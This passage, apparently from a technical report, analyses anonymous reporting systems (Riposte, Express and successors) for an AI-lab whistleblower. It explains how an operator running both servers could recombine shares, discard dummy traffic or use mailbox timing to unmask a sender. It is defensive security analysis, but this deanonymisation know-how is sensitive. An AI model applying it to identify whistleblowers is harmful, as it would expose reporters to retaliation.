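A scheme can be built to survive some collusion if there are more servers. It is T-private if any T of its k servers can put their queries together and still learn nothing about which record the reader wanted. Sun and Jafar (2016), in *The Capacity of Robust Private Information Retrieval with Colluding Databases*, worked out exactly what this costs. With M records, the least a reader can download for each bit of the record she wants is

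1 + T/k + (T/k)² + … + (T/k)^(M−1) bits.

The formula assumes records are so long that the size of the queries doesn't matter. With five servers and four records, a reader who fears no collusion downloads 1.25 times the length of her record. She downloads 1.62 times the length to protect against any two servers colluding, and 2.95 times to protect against any four. If all five might collude, she has to download the entire database, which is 4 times the length.

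Their smallest example has three servers, any two of which may collude, and two records of nine symbols each. A scrambled symbol is a random mixture of the symbols in one record. From each server, the reader requests two scrambled symbols of the record she wants, two of the other record, and the sum of one more scrambled symbol from each record. She downloads 15 symbols in all to read nine, and the extra six are the unsummed symbols of the other record.

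The unwanted record's nine scrambled symbols follow a pattern in which any six determine the other three. She receives six directly, uses them to calculate the three included in the sums, and subtracts those three, which leaves her with all nine symbols of the record she wanted. Two servers that pool their data have six mixtures of each record, too few to show the pattern, so the records look alike. All three servers together would have nine mixtures of each, enough to show which record's mixtures follow the pattern and so reveal which record she wanted.

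Writes can also be protected when servers collude. One version of Riposte tolerates collusion among all but one server. Its DPF keys still grow with the square root of the table size, but it uses public-key cryptography, which is orders of magnitude slower than the AES operations it replaces. *DDH-based schemes for multi-party Function Secret Sharing* (2026) reduces the key size to about the cube root of the table size, also with public-key techniques.

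None of this helps when there are only two servers, because the only coalition larger than one server is both of them, and at T = k the reader has to download everything. Sun and Jafar explain that servers that have pooled all their queries are "as strong as the user", because they know everything she asked.

Chor and colleagues had already proved the underlying result for a single server, and two fully colluding servers are equivalent to one. The eight one-bit records allow 256 possible databases. If fewer than 256 different conversations between reader and server could occur when the reader wants record 3, two different databases could produce the same conversation. Privacy requires that this conversation could also occur, with either database, if she wanted any other record, since otherwise the server could rule that record out. But the two databases differ in at least one record, say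 record 5. If she wanted that record, she could have the same conversation with both databases and would reach the same answer, which would be wrong for one of them. So there must be at least 256 possible conversations, and telling them apart takes eight bits, as many as the database contains.

The proof applies only to information-theoretic privacy. Single-server PIR avoids the full download by relying on computationally hard problems, and it has no second server to collude with. Relying on hard problems doesn't protect the split writes, because anyone with both shares can combine them.

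In these definitions, T counts colluding servers, whether they collude by agreement or because the same people administer them. TU Berlin's *T-Colluding PIR*, a page of teaching material, gives a shared operator as its first example of what can void the non-collusion assumption. The page describes T = 1 as adequate only when the administrators are independent and share no infrastructure. If an AI developer ran both servers, T would be 2.

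## Riposte and Express: messaging systems built on the split

A distributed point function (DPF) lets a sender write into a table without either server learning where. A messaging system also needs rules for who may read the table and when, and a defence against malicious users whose writes nobody can trace. Riposte and Express solve these problems differently, so their users have to trust different sets of servers.

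### Riposte's bulletin board

Riposte, which Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues presented in 2015 and issued in corrected form in 2017, is a public bulletin board that runs in rounds. In each round, a sender's software picks a random row of the board's table and uploads one secret share of the write to each of two database servers. When the round ends, the servers combine their tables and publish every message at once. A sender can encrypt a confidential report first so that only the recipient can read it.

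Observers can see who took part in a round, but they can't tell who wrote which message. The delay is necessary because the board is public. Eskandarian and colleagues point out that if each message appeared immediately, observers could tell that its author was whoever had connected last.

Operators can end a round after a fixed time (such as four hours), after a fixed number of requests (such as 10,000), or once everyone on a list has sent something. Waiting for a fixed number of requests is risky because only honest users count towards the anonymity set. An attacker who sends 9,999 of the 10,000 requests leaves the one remaining sender with no anonymity. A list keeps strangers out, but anyone on it could hold up the round by sending nothing.

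Within a round, the formal guarantee is that an attacker can't do noticeably better than guessing which of two honest users wrote which message. This holds even if the attacker controls all the other users and as many servers as the design tolerates, and chooses what the two honest users write.

The guarantee covers only a single round. Suppose the engineer from the earlier examples posts a report and then two follow-ups in later rounds. Anyone who recognises the three messages as related can look for people who took part in all three rounds, and that group may be small. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues treat these "intersection attacks" as a separate problem, though they note that larger anonymity sets make them harder.

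### When two messages land in the same row

Since senders choose rows at random, two messages sometimes end up in the same row, where they add together into nonsense. If m people write into a table of n rows, the share of messages that survive is about

1 − m/n + ½(m/n)².

For 95% of messages to survive, the table needs about 19.5 rows per message, or roughly 20,000 rows for 1,024 senders. The senders of the other 5% have to try again in a later round.

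Riposte can make do with a smaller table by having each sender write both the message and its square. Suppose one person writes 7 and another writes 50 into the same row. The row then holds 57, the sum of the messages, and 2,549, the sum of their squares. For any two numbers a and b,

2(a² + b²) − (a + b)² = (a − b)².

Here that gives 5,098 − 3,249 = 1,849, which is 43 squared. Two numbers that add up to 57 and differ by 43 must be 50 and 7, so both messages can be recovered. The real system does the same arithmetic modulo a large prime.

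Once the servers can recover both messages when two land in the same row, the table needs only 2.7 rows per message. Each row is twice as wide, but the table is still less than a third of its former size.

### The audit server

A vandal can send the two servers unrelated random shares, which add up to garbage in every row. One such request would destroy all the messages in the round, and the system's privacy protection would hide who sent it.

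The fastest version of Riposte adds a third machine, the audit server, to check each request before the database servers apply it. In a valid request, the two DPF keys have the same seed and the same bit in every row of the grid except one. Comparing their lists of seeds and bits directly would show the database servers which row is different, so each server first scrambles its list with a hash function, using random values that the audit server doesn't know. It then rotates the list by a secret number of places and sends it to the audit server, which accepts the request if the two lists differ in exactly one place.

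The auditor can see where the lists differ, but it can't identify the row without knowing the rotation. The sender's software also sends the auditor a fingerprint of each list, so the check fails if a database server has altered its list. A second comparison of the same kind checks the extra row of data that both keys contain.

This arrangement is why Riposte's three-server version fails if any two servers collude. Both database servers know the rotation, so either one could work with the auditor to find the exact position of every write. Once the board appeared, they could read what each person had written. At least two of the three servers therefore have to be honest, whereas a two-server system needs only one honest server.

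The audit in the 2015 paper contained an error. Elette Boyle and Yuval Ishai, two of the cryptographers who developed the tree-based DPF, pointed it out and discussed a repair with Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues.

The slower version of Riposte, which needs only one honest server, replaces the auditor with a zero-knowledge proof that the sender attaches to each request. The proof shows that the request is valid without revealing anything else about it. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues designed these proofs but didn't implement them, so their timings for this version are optimistic. Even without the proofs, a cluster of eight servers took 3.44 seconds to process one request for a table of 1,024 rows. With a million rows, a request would take nearly an hour, compared with about 0.3 seconds in the three-server version.

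### If the servers turn bad later

Riposte limits the damage if an attacker takes over every server after a message arrives. By then the servers have added each request into a running total, so even an attacker who seizes all their data and secret keys before the round ends can't work out who sent what. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues conclude that senders need the servers to be honest only at the moment of upload. This presumably assumes that the servers keep no copies of individual requests.

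Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues also suggest that people could submit their requests through Tor. Even if all the servers colluded, they would then have to defeat Tor to identify a sender. Tor would give less protection against an employer that could watch both ends of the connection.

### Nearly three million requests

In the largest test, three Riposte servers with four-core processors ran for 32 hours and handled 2,895,216 requests, about 25 per second. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues describe this as an anonymity set of that many users, the largest anyone had built in a system that resists traffic analysis. A few test machines simulated the users by generating all the requests.

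The table had only 65,536 rows of 160 bytes, far too few for everyone to post. The design relies on most people only wanting to read the board. Readers' software sends an empty request, which always goes to the first row and looks the same to each server as a real one. To hide each poster among a million people with this table, a round would have to last at least 11 hours, and about 0.3% of those people could post.

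A whistleblower can often wait that long, but a small anonymity set is a more serious problem. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues warn that if only ten people could have written a message, an employer could retaliate against all ten without breaking the system. They call this the "punish-them-all" attack. It would be impractical against a million people, but a channel limited to one company's staff could never have an anonymity set that large.

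### How Express delivers without rounds

Express replaces the public board with private mailboxes and needs neither rounds nor an audit server. To register a mailbox, the recipient's software creates two secret keys and sends one to each server. The servers reply with an address, which the recipient passes on to the sender.

The address consists of the mailbox's position in the table and a random 128-bit number called a virtual address. The position takes about 20 bits if there are a million mailboxes. To write, the sender's software makes DPF keys as though the table had 2^128 slots, one for every possible virtual address. The servers expand the keys only at the addresses in use, so their work depends on the number of real mailboxes. This is practical only because Express uses the tree-based DPF. With Riposte's grid, the keys for a table that size would be too long to use.

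Virtual addresses stop a malicious user from writing garbage into a particular mailbox. An audit would not reject such a write, because it is well formed, but the user would have to guess the mailbox's 128-bit address to target it. Both servers hold the full list of addresses unencrypted, since the addresses are meant only to keep out malicious users.

Because people can read at any time, an attacker could copy every mailbox before and after each write and see which one had changed, even if the contents were encrypted. Express prevents this by having both servers re-encrypt every mailbox after each write. Each server encrypts its half of a mailbox with the key that the owner gave it. To anyone without both keys, the new contents look like unrelated random data, whether or not a message has arrived.

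This works even if only one server re-encrypts. An attacker who runs server A knows every address and all of A's keys, but the halves from server B still look random. To save work, the servers re-encrypt a mailbox only when somebody reads it.

When the owner checks a mailbox, each server returns its encrypted half and resets the mailbox to zero. The owner's software decrypts the two halves with the two keys and adds them to recover the message.

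Writes add to whatever is already in a mailbox, so a second message that arrives before the owner has read the first will garble both. Each mailbox is therefore meant for a single sender, and a recipient who expects several documents from one sender can register several mailboxes for them.

### Checking a write without seeing it

Express's servers have to confirm that each write touches at most one mailbox, without finding out which one. They use a test that Boyle, Gilboa and Ishai devised. Let w_i be the amount that a request adds to mailbox i, and let m be the sum of all these amounts. After receiving the sender's shares, the servers generate a random number r_i for each mailbox and check that

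(Σ w_i r_i)² − m · Σ w_i r_i² = 0.

Suppose there are four mailboxes, the random numbers are 3, 8, 2 and 5, and the request adds 7 to mailbox 3. The first sum is 7 × 2 = 14, and its square is 196. The second sum is 7 × 2² = 28, and multiplying it by 7 also gives 196. The difference is zero, so the request passes.

Now suppose a vandal's request also adds 5 to mailbox 1. The first sum becomes 15 + 14 = 29, and its square is 841. The second becomes 45 + 28 = 73, and multiplying it by m = 12 gives 876. The difference is −35, so the servers reject the request. In general, if a request adds a and b to two mailboxes with random numbers r and s, the result is −ab(r − s)², which is zero only if the two random numbers are equal. Express draws each random number from about 2^128 possibilities.

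Neither server knows any w_i, but each can calculate its own share of m and of the two sums. The servers have to carry out the remaining two multiplications together.

If both servers follow the rules, they learn only whether the request is valid. But a malicious server can use the test result to check a guess about the destination. Suppose server A suspects that the engineer is writing to mailbox 1. It secretly adds 5 to its own share for that mailbox and runs the test as usual. If she is writing to mailbox 1, the combined request still touches only one mailbox and passes. If she is writing to mailbox 3, the request now touches two mailboxes and fails, like the vandal's.

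Eskandarian and colleagues close this gap with a secret-shared non-interactive proof (SNIP), a technique from an earlier system for collecting private statistics. The servers give the sender's software the random numbers they are using. The software has the message and the mailbox address, so it can compute the correct values and prove that they satisfy the equation. It splits the proof into two shares and sends one to each server.

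The proof turns the two multiplications into a statement about polynomials. If c is the first sum and C is the second, the servers need to check that c × c equals m × C. The sender's software builds a polynomial f that passes through c and m, and another, g, that passes through c and C. It multiplies them to get a third, h, which contains both products. The servers hold shares of all three and check that f(t) × g(t) = h(t) at a random point t. The software also gives f and g random starting values, so that nobody can learn anything about the message from the numbers the servers reveal during this check.

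If server A changes its share now, its values no longer fit the sender's proof. The check fails whichever mailbox the server tampered with, so the server learns nothing about the destination from the failure. The sender's part of the audit takes under 5 microseconds, however many mailboxes there are.

### What Express hides, and from whom

Express's security proof assumes an attacker who controls one of the two servers, any number of users and the whole network. This attacker learns who connected, when, and how much they sent. It could have convincingly imitated everything else it sees without having the request, so the request doesn't reveal its destination.

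The proof doesn't cover an attacker who owns the mailbox. Because messages arrive immediately, a recipient who also runs a server could check the mailbox after every connection. If a report appears just after the engineer's computer connects, the recipient knows she sent it. The attack needs only one dishonest server, or none if the recipient can watch the network.

This hardly matters when the recipient is a journalist who has already met the source, but it matters much more when the recipient is a company's safety office, which might be the party the engineer wants to hide from. Riposte's rounds protect her better in that case, because the recipient sees her message only when all the others in the round appear.

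Express also doesn't hide reads. Anyone running a server can see which mailbox a person is checking, so owners have to check at regular intervals, whatever messages they receive. If a safety officer started checking every hour after getting a serious report, the change could reveal something about who was writing.

Unprotected reads are a particular problem for replies. An engineer who only sends messages through Express never has to check a mailbox, but she would have to check one to get the monthly updates that California law requires. Eskandarian and colleagues say that Express can carry two-way conversations, but only if it runs in rounds, as earlier systems do.

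Senders can attach a code that lets recipients detect whether a malicious server has altered a message, but the system cannot force a server to deliver messages.

### Cover traffic and first contact

Eskandarian and colleagues suggest that news organisations could supply Express with cover traffic by adding a small program to their websites that sends dummy messages from the browsers of visitors who agree to take part. An earlier system called Conscript introduced this idea. The dummy messages go to a special mailbox whose keys no user holds, and neither server can tell them from real ones. If even one large site does this, every organisation that receives messages through Express benefits.

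The program is small and fast enough for this to be plausible. On an old laptop, the program took 51 milliseconds to prepare a message, while the home pages of three major newspapers took between 2.2 and 5.4 seconds to load. It would add less than 1.5% to the size of those pages. Running such a program in people's browsers raises ethical and security questions, which Eskandarian and colleagues leave to the Conscript paper. They also note that real and dummy messages must follow the same pattern, since a lunchtime visit to a news site doesn't explain a message sent at 3 a.m.

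If a manager knows that only six people could have written a report, dummy messages from the other five would help the engineer who wrote it, but dummy messages from the public would do little.

A sender also needs a mailbox address before writing. A journalist could hand out business cards with addresses printed on them as QR codes. This is simple, but the journalist has to meet the source. And since each mailbox is for one sender, a safety office that gave every employee a personal address would know who had written as soon as a message arrived.

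Eskandarian and colleagues also describe a way to make contact without meeting, using a modified version of Riposte. The sender picks a random mailbox address, encrypts it with the recipient's public key and posts it anonymously on a Riposte board. The recipient downloads all the day's messages, finds the ones their private key can decrypt, and registers those mailboxes. With Express's DPFs and audit, the board can run on the same two servers without a separate auditor.

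### Express measured against Riposte

Eskandarian and colleagues ran both systems on 16-core cloud machines in a single data centre. With 160-byte messages and a table of 2^14 (16,384) mailboxes, a sender exchanged 5.39 kilobytes with the servers per write in Express and 69 kilobytes in Riposte. The gap grows with the table because Riposte's keys get longer, while Express's keys stay the same length because they always cover 2^128 addresses. With 2^20 (about a million) mailboxes, Riposte used 101 times as much data as Express on the sender's side and 195 times as much on the servers' side.

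| | Express | Riposte |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's traffic per write, 2^14 mailboxes | 5.39 KB | 69 KB |
| Server's traffic per write, 2^14 mailboxes | 8.34 KB | 208 KB, plus 13.8 KB for the auditor |
| Hosting for 24 hours | $24.68 | $37.25 |
| Data charges per million messages, 2^20 mailboxes | $0.05 | $4.21 |

The sender's computer took 20 milliseconds to prepare a one-kilobyte message, however many mailboxes there were. Express's servers processed between 1.4 and 6.3 times as many one-kilobyte messages per second as Riposte's. With 100,000 mailboxes, Express cost 5.9 times less to run per million messages, which Eskandarian and colleagues round to six. That figure covers cloud charges but not the pay of the engineers who would maintain the system.

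Much of the data saving comes from the tree-based DPF. The two systems also aren't fully comparable, since Riposte publishes messages to everyone and was set up to lose 5% of them to collisions.

Express slows down as the number of mailboxes grows, because both servers must process every mailbox for every write. Writing and then reading a one-kilobyte message took 210 milliseconds with 10,000 mailboxes and 15 seconds with a million. Speed is unlikely to be the obstacle for one company's reporting channel, which would have at most thousands of mailboxes. The test machines were all close together, so delays would be somewhat longer if two organisations ran servers in different places.

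### Flaws that later systems found

*Spectrum* (Newman, Servan-Schreiber and Devadas, 2022) describes an "audit attack" on Riposte, and on Express if someone adapts it for public broadcasts. A malicious server spoils its part of the audit for one person, so that both servers discard that person's request. If an expected message then doesn't appear, that person was probably its author. The honest server can't tell whether the sender or the other server was at fault, so the attacker can try again in the next round. With 1,000 honest users, each attempt has at least a one in a thousand chance of exposing a given broadcaster.

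Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues dismissed the wrongful rejection of requests by a server as a denial of service, which Riposte doesn't try to prevent. The audit attack shows that blocking a person's message can also reveal who sent it. Express's SNIP doesn't help, because it hides the destination during the audit, while the attack relies on what appears in public afterwards. Messages in the original Express are private, so the server would need the recipient's help to see whether one was missing. But a recipient willing to help could already identify the sender by watching the mailbox.

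Spectrum, designed for broadcasting large files, has each user attach an encrypted backup of their request. If an audit fails, the servers decrypt the backup, prove that they did so correctly, and repeat the audit. If the request passes this time, one of the servers must have tampered with it, and the honest server shuts the protocol down. An attacker therefore gets one guess instead of an unlimited number. Newman and colleagues report that Spectrum could broadcast a one-gigabyte file with an anonymity set of 10,000 in 13 hours and 20 minutes, for about $6.84. It runs on two or more servers and keeps the non-collusion assumption that at least one of them is honest.

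*Sabre* (2022) reduces the work servers do to audit each request. In Riposte and Express, that work grows in proportion to the size of the table, so an attacker can tie up the servers with a flood of bad requests. In Sabre, it grows only with the logarithm of the table size, and Sabre's designers expect the system to scale to anonymity sets of tens of millions. Sabre keeps the basic structure of Riposte and Express, and presumably their non-collusion assumption.

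### Two-server systems since 2025

*Kerblam* (Jia, Das and colleagues, 2025) is designed to hide recipients as well as senders. Its servers keep all messages in one list rather than in mailboxes, with each message's address split into secret shares. When someone asks for their messages, the servers shuffle the list in an order that neither of them knows, then work out which messages match. This lets them hand over the right messages without learning their positions in the original list, which would reveal who sent them.

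Jia and colleagues also point out a flaw in the codes that earlier systems use to detect altered messages. A malicious server could alter one person's message and then ask a colluding recipient whether any message had failed the check. If one had, the server would know that the person had written to that recipient. Kerblam's servers check the codes jointly before delivering anything, without seeing the messages.

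With about a million stored messages of one kilobyte, Kerblam took 5.577 seconds to send and retrieve one. Jia and colleagues compare this with 15 seconds for Express, but their hardware was newer. Their main proof covers servers that follow the protocol and only watch, and Kerblam has separate defences against particular kinds of cheating. In the proof, the attacker can see who sends a message and when, so a recipient who checked after every arrival could still identify senders by timing. Kerblam assumes its two servers don't collude.

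An MIT CSAIL abstract for a talk by Darya Kaviani of UC Berkeley describes Myco, a system that reduces the work servers must do to handle many users. That work grows with N log² N, where N is the number of users, whereas in earlier systems with comparable guarantees it grew with N². Myco, too, depends on splitting trust between two servers. People write to one server and read from the other, and the first passes messages to the second in a way that hides which write corresponds to which read.

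Other designers have moved away from the two-server model. *Hidden Services Protocol for Mixnets* (2026) contrasts Kerblam with its own system, NymHS, which sends traffic through a decentralised network of relays that mix messages. NymHS is meant for websites and other services that need to hide their location, and for their visitors.

The most recent two-server design is Pepper, a broadcast system that Li, Wang and Mi published in June 2026. They criticise Express and Spectrum for relying on a separate, unspecified system to set up addresses or channels, which is a little harsh on Express, since it outlines one based on Riposte. Pepper has its own setup step, in which a broadcaster splits a registration request between the two servers. The servers check the request without learning who wants which channel, then publish the completed registrations. When users send eight messages at a time,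 Pepper's throughput is 13.6 to 20 times that of Spectrum.

Li and colleagues also note that a malicious server in Express could leak virtual addresses to a malicious user. The user could then vandalise mailboxes but wouldn't learn from the leak who had written to them, and the server could already destroy the messages itself.

Pepper keeps the assumption that at least one server is honest, but it lets each broadcaster choose a pair of servers from the many listed in a public directory. Volunteers who already operate Tor relays or servers for the social network Mastodon might run these pairs. Somebody has to make sure that the two servers in each pair are independent. Li and colleagues suggest leaving this to a trusted organisation or a verifiable random process, and they treat the details as outside the scope of their design. Pepper's audits check the messages that users send, so they would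 not detect that both servers in a pair had the same owner.

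## What one organisation learns when it runs both servers

Suppose an AI developer installs Express or Riposte exactly as published and runs all the servers itself. The engineer's computer still splits each message into random-looking shares, and the servers still process them in the usual way. But all the shares now arrive at one organisation, which can combine them whenever it likes. (Pung is a different case, because its designers assumed a single untrusted operator from the start.)

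### Putting the shares back together

In the earlier reading example, server A received the list {1, 4, 6} and server B received {1, 3, 4, 6}. Each list on its own looked like the result of coin flips, but anyone who has both can see that they differ only at record 3, which is the record the reader wanted.

In the writing example, the engineer sent (23, 88, 41, 5) to A and (78, 13, 67, 96) to B. An organisation that runs both servers can combine these shares with four additions modulo 101. The result is (0, 0, 7, 0), which shows that she wrote 7 into mailbox 3. The organisation can also tell that both shares came from her computer, because it connected to both servers.

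An operator with logs from both servers would have to match up the two halves of each request, which the systems already do. In Riposte, each server's share comes with a hash of the other share so that the audit server can pair them. Express's servers also have to pair the shares, since they check every write together.

To learn who wrote what, the operator needs either the individual requests or frequent snapshots of the tables, which can reveal as much as a log of the requests. After the engineer's colleague wrote 50 into mailbox 1, A's table was (83, 97, 17, 35) and B's was (68, 4, 91, 66). These add up to (50, 0, 7, 0), which shows both messages but not who wrote which. If the operator had also saved a copy of each table before the colleague's write, it could subtract the old from the new. For server A that gives (60, 9, 77, 30), the share the colleague sent.

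Compressing the shares into distributed point function (DPF) keys doesn't change this. With Riposte's grid, the operator finds the one row where the two keys have different seeds, stretches both seeds, and adds the results to the extra row of data. The message then appears in its column. With Express's tree, the operator expands both keys at every registered address and adds the results. Express's servers already expand the keys for every write, so the only extra work is the addition.

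### Why the proofs don't apply

An operator that holds both of a DPF's keys can do all of these calculations without breaking a cipher. The two keys must add up to the message for the system to work, so an operator with both can recover it too. The privacy condition covers only one key at a time.

Express's security proof uses a simulator, as the definition of a DPF does, but this one has to imitate everything the attacker sees. In Eskandarian and colleagues' appendix, the simulator receives a list of the honest users who connected, with the time and size of each message, but no destinations or contents. From this list, it can convincingly imitate what one server sees. To imitate both servers, it would need to produce two keys that add up to the engineer's message at the right address, and it has neither.

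Riposte's proof uses a game, so we can calculate what happens when the condition fails. The attacker picks which servers to control, up to a limit, and decides what each honest user will write. A referee shuffles the users' requests and gives the attacker the controlled servers' shares of each one. The referee then flips a coin to choose between revealing the true shuffle and a new random one, and the attacker must say which it is. Within the server limit, no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than guessing.

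Now remove the limit and let the attacker control every server. It can add up the shares of each request, see which message is inside, and so work out the true shuffle. It then goes wrong only if the new random shuffle happens to be identical to the true one. If there are h honest users and they all write different messages, the attacker's chance of winning is

1 − 1/(2 × h!),

where h! is the number of ways to order h users. That is 75% with two users. With ten, the attacker loses about once in seven million games.

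Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues do not consider whether Riposte stays secure against an attacker that runs every server, because their security definition limits how many servers an attacker can control. An AI developer that ran every server would exceed that limit in both versions of Riposte.

### What Express would no longer hide

An operator with both shares can see exactly which mailbox a message is for, because both Express servers hold the full list of mailbox addresses. Express doesn't hide reads, so the operator also knows who checks that mailbox.

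The operator can read the message by adding the two shares of the request as they arrive. It can also wait and unlock the mailbox, because each server holds one of the two keys that the owner supplied.

The operator can also identify the dummy messages, which in Express all go to one special address that the servers maintain. Suppose 1,000 staff computers each send a dummy message on the day the engineer sends her report. One server's records would contain 1,001 indistinguishable writes. With both servers' records, the operator can discard the 1,000 that went to the dummy address, leaving only hers. It could discard the empty requests from Riposte's readers in the same way.

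Running both servers also makes it easier to suppress a report. A malicious operator with only one server can destroy messages but can't tell which ones are worth destroying. An operator with both could read a report and then reset the mailbox to zero, so that it looks as if nobody had written.

The engineer's software could encrypt her report for the recipient before splitting it. An operator without the recipient's private key could not read the report, but would still know that she had written to the safety office, and when. Ordinary encrypted e-mail would give her roughly the same protection. If the safety office belongs to the organisation that runs the servers, that organisation also has the key.

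Encryption can hide slightly more in Riposte, where recipients download the whole board and find their messages by trying to decrypt them. If the encrypted text doesn't reveal whose key it was made for, an operator who ran all the servers would learn which post was the engineer's but not who it was for. This would matter little at a company where every report goes to the same office.

### Why nobody would notice

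An operator can pool the two servers' records without changing anything that users see. The servers answer every request correctly and on time, and the operator copies the records afterwards. Traffic between the servers isn't suspicious either, because Express's servers have to exchange messages to check each write. Chor and colleagues also allowed their servers to communicate, for example to update the database.

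*More is Merrier* (Gong, Henry and colleagues, 2022) explains why collusion is hard to prove even between separate operators. Operators can use channels that nobody observes, and they may not know who they are colluding with. The paper also assumes that an operator could fabricate the record of such a conversation, so either side can deny that it took place. It concludes that the problem cannot be solved within the retrieval protocol. When one organisation runs both servers, an employee with access to both sets of logs can combine them alone, so there may be no conversation to discover.

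Cryptographic proofs can catch some misbehaviour by colluding servers. *Silent Guardians* mentions a technique in which all the servers jointly prove that their output is correct, so they can't alter it undetected even if they all collude. But a server that only copies its data still produces the correct output, so the proof wouldn't reveal the copying.

The usual deterrents also depend on the operators being separate. *MORSE*, a scheme for computing on data split between two cloud providers, relies on their rivalry. *MORSE* (2024) argues that if one provider reveals its shares of the data, the other gains evidence of a leak, which it can use to seek a penalty under privacy law and take the first provider's customers. When one organisation runs both servers, there is no rival to collect the evidence.

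Gong and colleagues try to create this kind of distrust with money. They illustrate this with a game in which a host splits a secret bit among several players. The first to guess it correctly wins $2 and each of the others loses $4, while a wrong guess costs the guesser $4. Two players could pool their shares and learn the bit, but each would then be equally likely to win $2 or lose $4. That is an average loss of $1 each, so they are better off not pooling. If one person controlled both players, that person could learn the bit, make no guess and lose nothing.

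Their full scheme for database servers works in a similar way. Servers earn a fee for each answer and pay a penalty if they are caught colluding. With two servers, the simplest case, collusion is unprofitable if the fee plus half the penalty exceeds the value of the secret. The scheme depends on one colluder reporting the other. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that it fails against what they call strong coalitions, whose members trust each other completely and don't respond to the incentives. Two servers run by the same organisation form about as strong a coalition as possible.

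Other precautions also become much less effective. An organisation can't make a binding contract with itself. The RFC Editor document on partitioning suggests splitting the data among more parties, but extra servers don't help if the same organisation runs them. An outside audit could still be useful, but it would show only what the auditors found at the time.

### Records that can wait

If the operator keeps both sets of requests, it can combine them months after a report arrives to identify the sender. A leak investigation or a lawsuit could give it a reason to.

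An organisation running both servers could easily store a complete record of the traffic. The compression that makes cover traffic practical in Express also reduces each short message to about 5.4 kilobytes of traffic, so a record of a million writes would take up only about 5.4 gigabytes.

Riposte's running totals offer some protection if the operator later decides to identify senders, since an operator that has kept no copies of individual requests can't reconstruct them. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues point out that mix networks, which collect and shuffle encrypted messages, lack this protection. If an attacker controls the first server from the start and takes over the others once a batch has arrived, it can identify every sender in the batch. Riposte also assumes that its encrypted connections have forward secrecy, meaning that someone who recorded the traffic can't decrypt it later by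 stealing the servers' long-term keys.

A developer that ran Riposte honestly and deleted everything could therefore be unable to identify a past reporter, even if new management wanted to. But staff would have to trust that it had deleted everything, including routine copies. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues suggest running each server as a cluster of machines that replicate one another, in case one breaks down. Such clusters normally log requests so that every machine can apply them in the same order. The individual shares stay in those logs until somebody clears them.

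*When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) calculates how much colluding parties must stand to lose before collusion stops being worthwhile. If a leaked share stays usable and gains the group one unit of value in each of T rounds, the group must have at least T units at stake, so no fixed penalty is enough if the system runs indefinitely. Express's mailbox keys seem to stay usable in this way, since a mailbox keeps the same two keys from one message to the next. If server B's keys leaked once to server A's operator, that operator would have both keys to every existing mailbox and could use them on later messages too.

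### When the recipient is also an operator

In their proof for Express, Eskandarian and colleagues assume that the attacker controls none of the people honest users write to, so the proof doesn't cover an attacker who owns the mailbox. If the developer's safety office owns the mailbox and the developer runs even one server, the guarantee doesn't cover the engineer's report.

The proof fails without this restriction. When the attacker asks to read a mailbox, the simulator answers on behalf of the honest server with an encryption of zero. An attacker without that server's key can't tell this from the real contents. But the mailbox's owner has both keys and would find a report in the real system and none in the simulation, so the owner could tell the two apart.

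This gap allows the timing attack described earlier, in which the recipient checks the mailbox after every connection. Dummy messages don't prevent it, because they never make a report appear in the safety office's mailbox.

If the office checked only at midnight, it would learn only that one of the day's senders had written. But Express lets owners check as often as they like. Each check goes to both servers, so an independent operator of the second server might notice an owner who checked after every write. If the developer ran both servers, no outsider would see the pattern.

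Riposte's rounds prevent this attack, and its proof covers a recipient who runs one server. The attacker in the security game already sees the whole board at the end, so a recipient who reads the board has no more information than that attacker.

| Servers the recipient runs | Express | Riposte, three-server version |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not covered: timing reveals the sender if the recipient can see who connects | Covered |
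| One | Not covered: the server's records show who connects and when | Covered |
| Two | Not covered: the recipient can combine the shares | Not covered: the recipient can work out who wrote each message |

### The developer and the regulator

The developer is in the best position to use what it learns. It has the staff list, knows who worked on the skipped test, and may record who connects to what on its own network. It can also punish the person it identifies. If it runs both servers, it can recover the report and the sender directly. If it runs one Express server, or only watches its network closely, its safety office can try to identify the sender from timing instead.

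A regulator that runs both servers can also match each report to the computer that sent it. But if the engineer writes from home, the regulator sees a network address and may need an internet provider's help to link it to a name. The regulator can't dismiss her, but its record could reach her employer through a breach, a court order or a careless official. Her protection would then depend on confidentiality rules, such as the AI Office's promise to get a reporter's consent before sharing identifying information.

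Express's main guarantee would also do little at a regulator that owned every mailbox, because anyone who saw the engineer connect would know that any real message was for the regulator, whichever mailbox it went to. The split between the two servers would mostly serve to hide real messages among dummy ones, and a regulator running both servers could tell them apart.

The developer couldn't do this if the regulator ran both servers and kept their data to itself. The developer would then be an outsider with no server and no mailbox, and Express's proof covers that kind of attacker. But the second server would add little protection unless someone broke into the first. An ordinary encrypted connection to a single server, with the same padding and dummy messages, would hide about as much from an outsider.

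### One vendor, one account, one order

One party can have access to both servers even when different organisations are responsible for them. The earlier example of a hotline vendor that seems to serve both OpenAI and the AI Office has a parallel in the blockchain industry. Dauterman and colleagues describe firms such as Blockdaemon, which run servers for organisations that want to start a shared ledger quickly. The ledger is meant to spread trust across many servers, but an attacker who compromises one of these firms could gain control of a large fraction of those servers. If a developer and an outside partner each hired the same firm to run their Express server, that firm would have both shares.

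Cloud accounts can create the same problem as backed-up keys, because using two cloud providers doesn't help if one set of credentials controls both servers. The software doesn't check for this. Eskandarian and colleagues ran both test servers in a single data centre, which was reasonable for measuring speed, and the protocol worked normally.

Records are also simpler to obtain by legal order when one organisation runs both servers. If the developer runs both, a single order can cover all the records, and there is no second operator to contest it. The same is true if a regulator runs both and a court orders it to disclose its files.

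### The sender's own computer

All of these guarantees also assume that the sender's computer has not been compromised. Her software has the full text and the address before it splits the report into two shares, so anyone who controls the computer can copy all of this without access to either server.

An employer often controls its employees' laptops. It can decide which programs they run and install software that records the screen or keyboard. A particular developer may not monitor reports this way, but the proofs offer no protection if it does. Express and Riposte both allow the attacker to control many users' computers, and guarantee privacy only for the remaining honest users. Under these definitions, an engineer whose employer controls her laptop would count as one of the attacker's users.

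Express can run as a small program on a web page, and whoever supplies the page can change the program. A developer that supplied both the program and the laptop could learn what a staff member wrote even if two unrelated organisations ran the servers perfectly.

### What an internal split can still do

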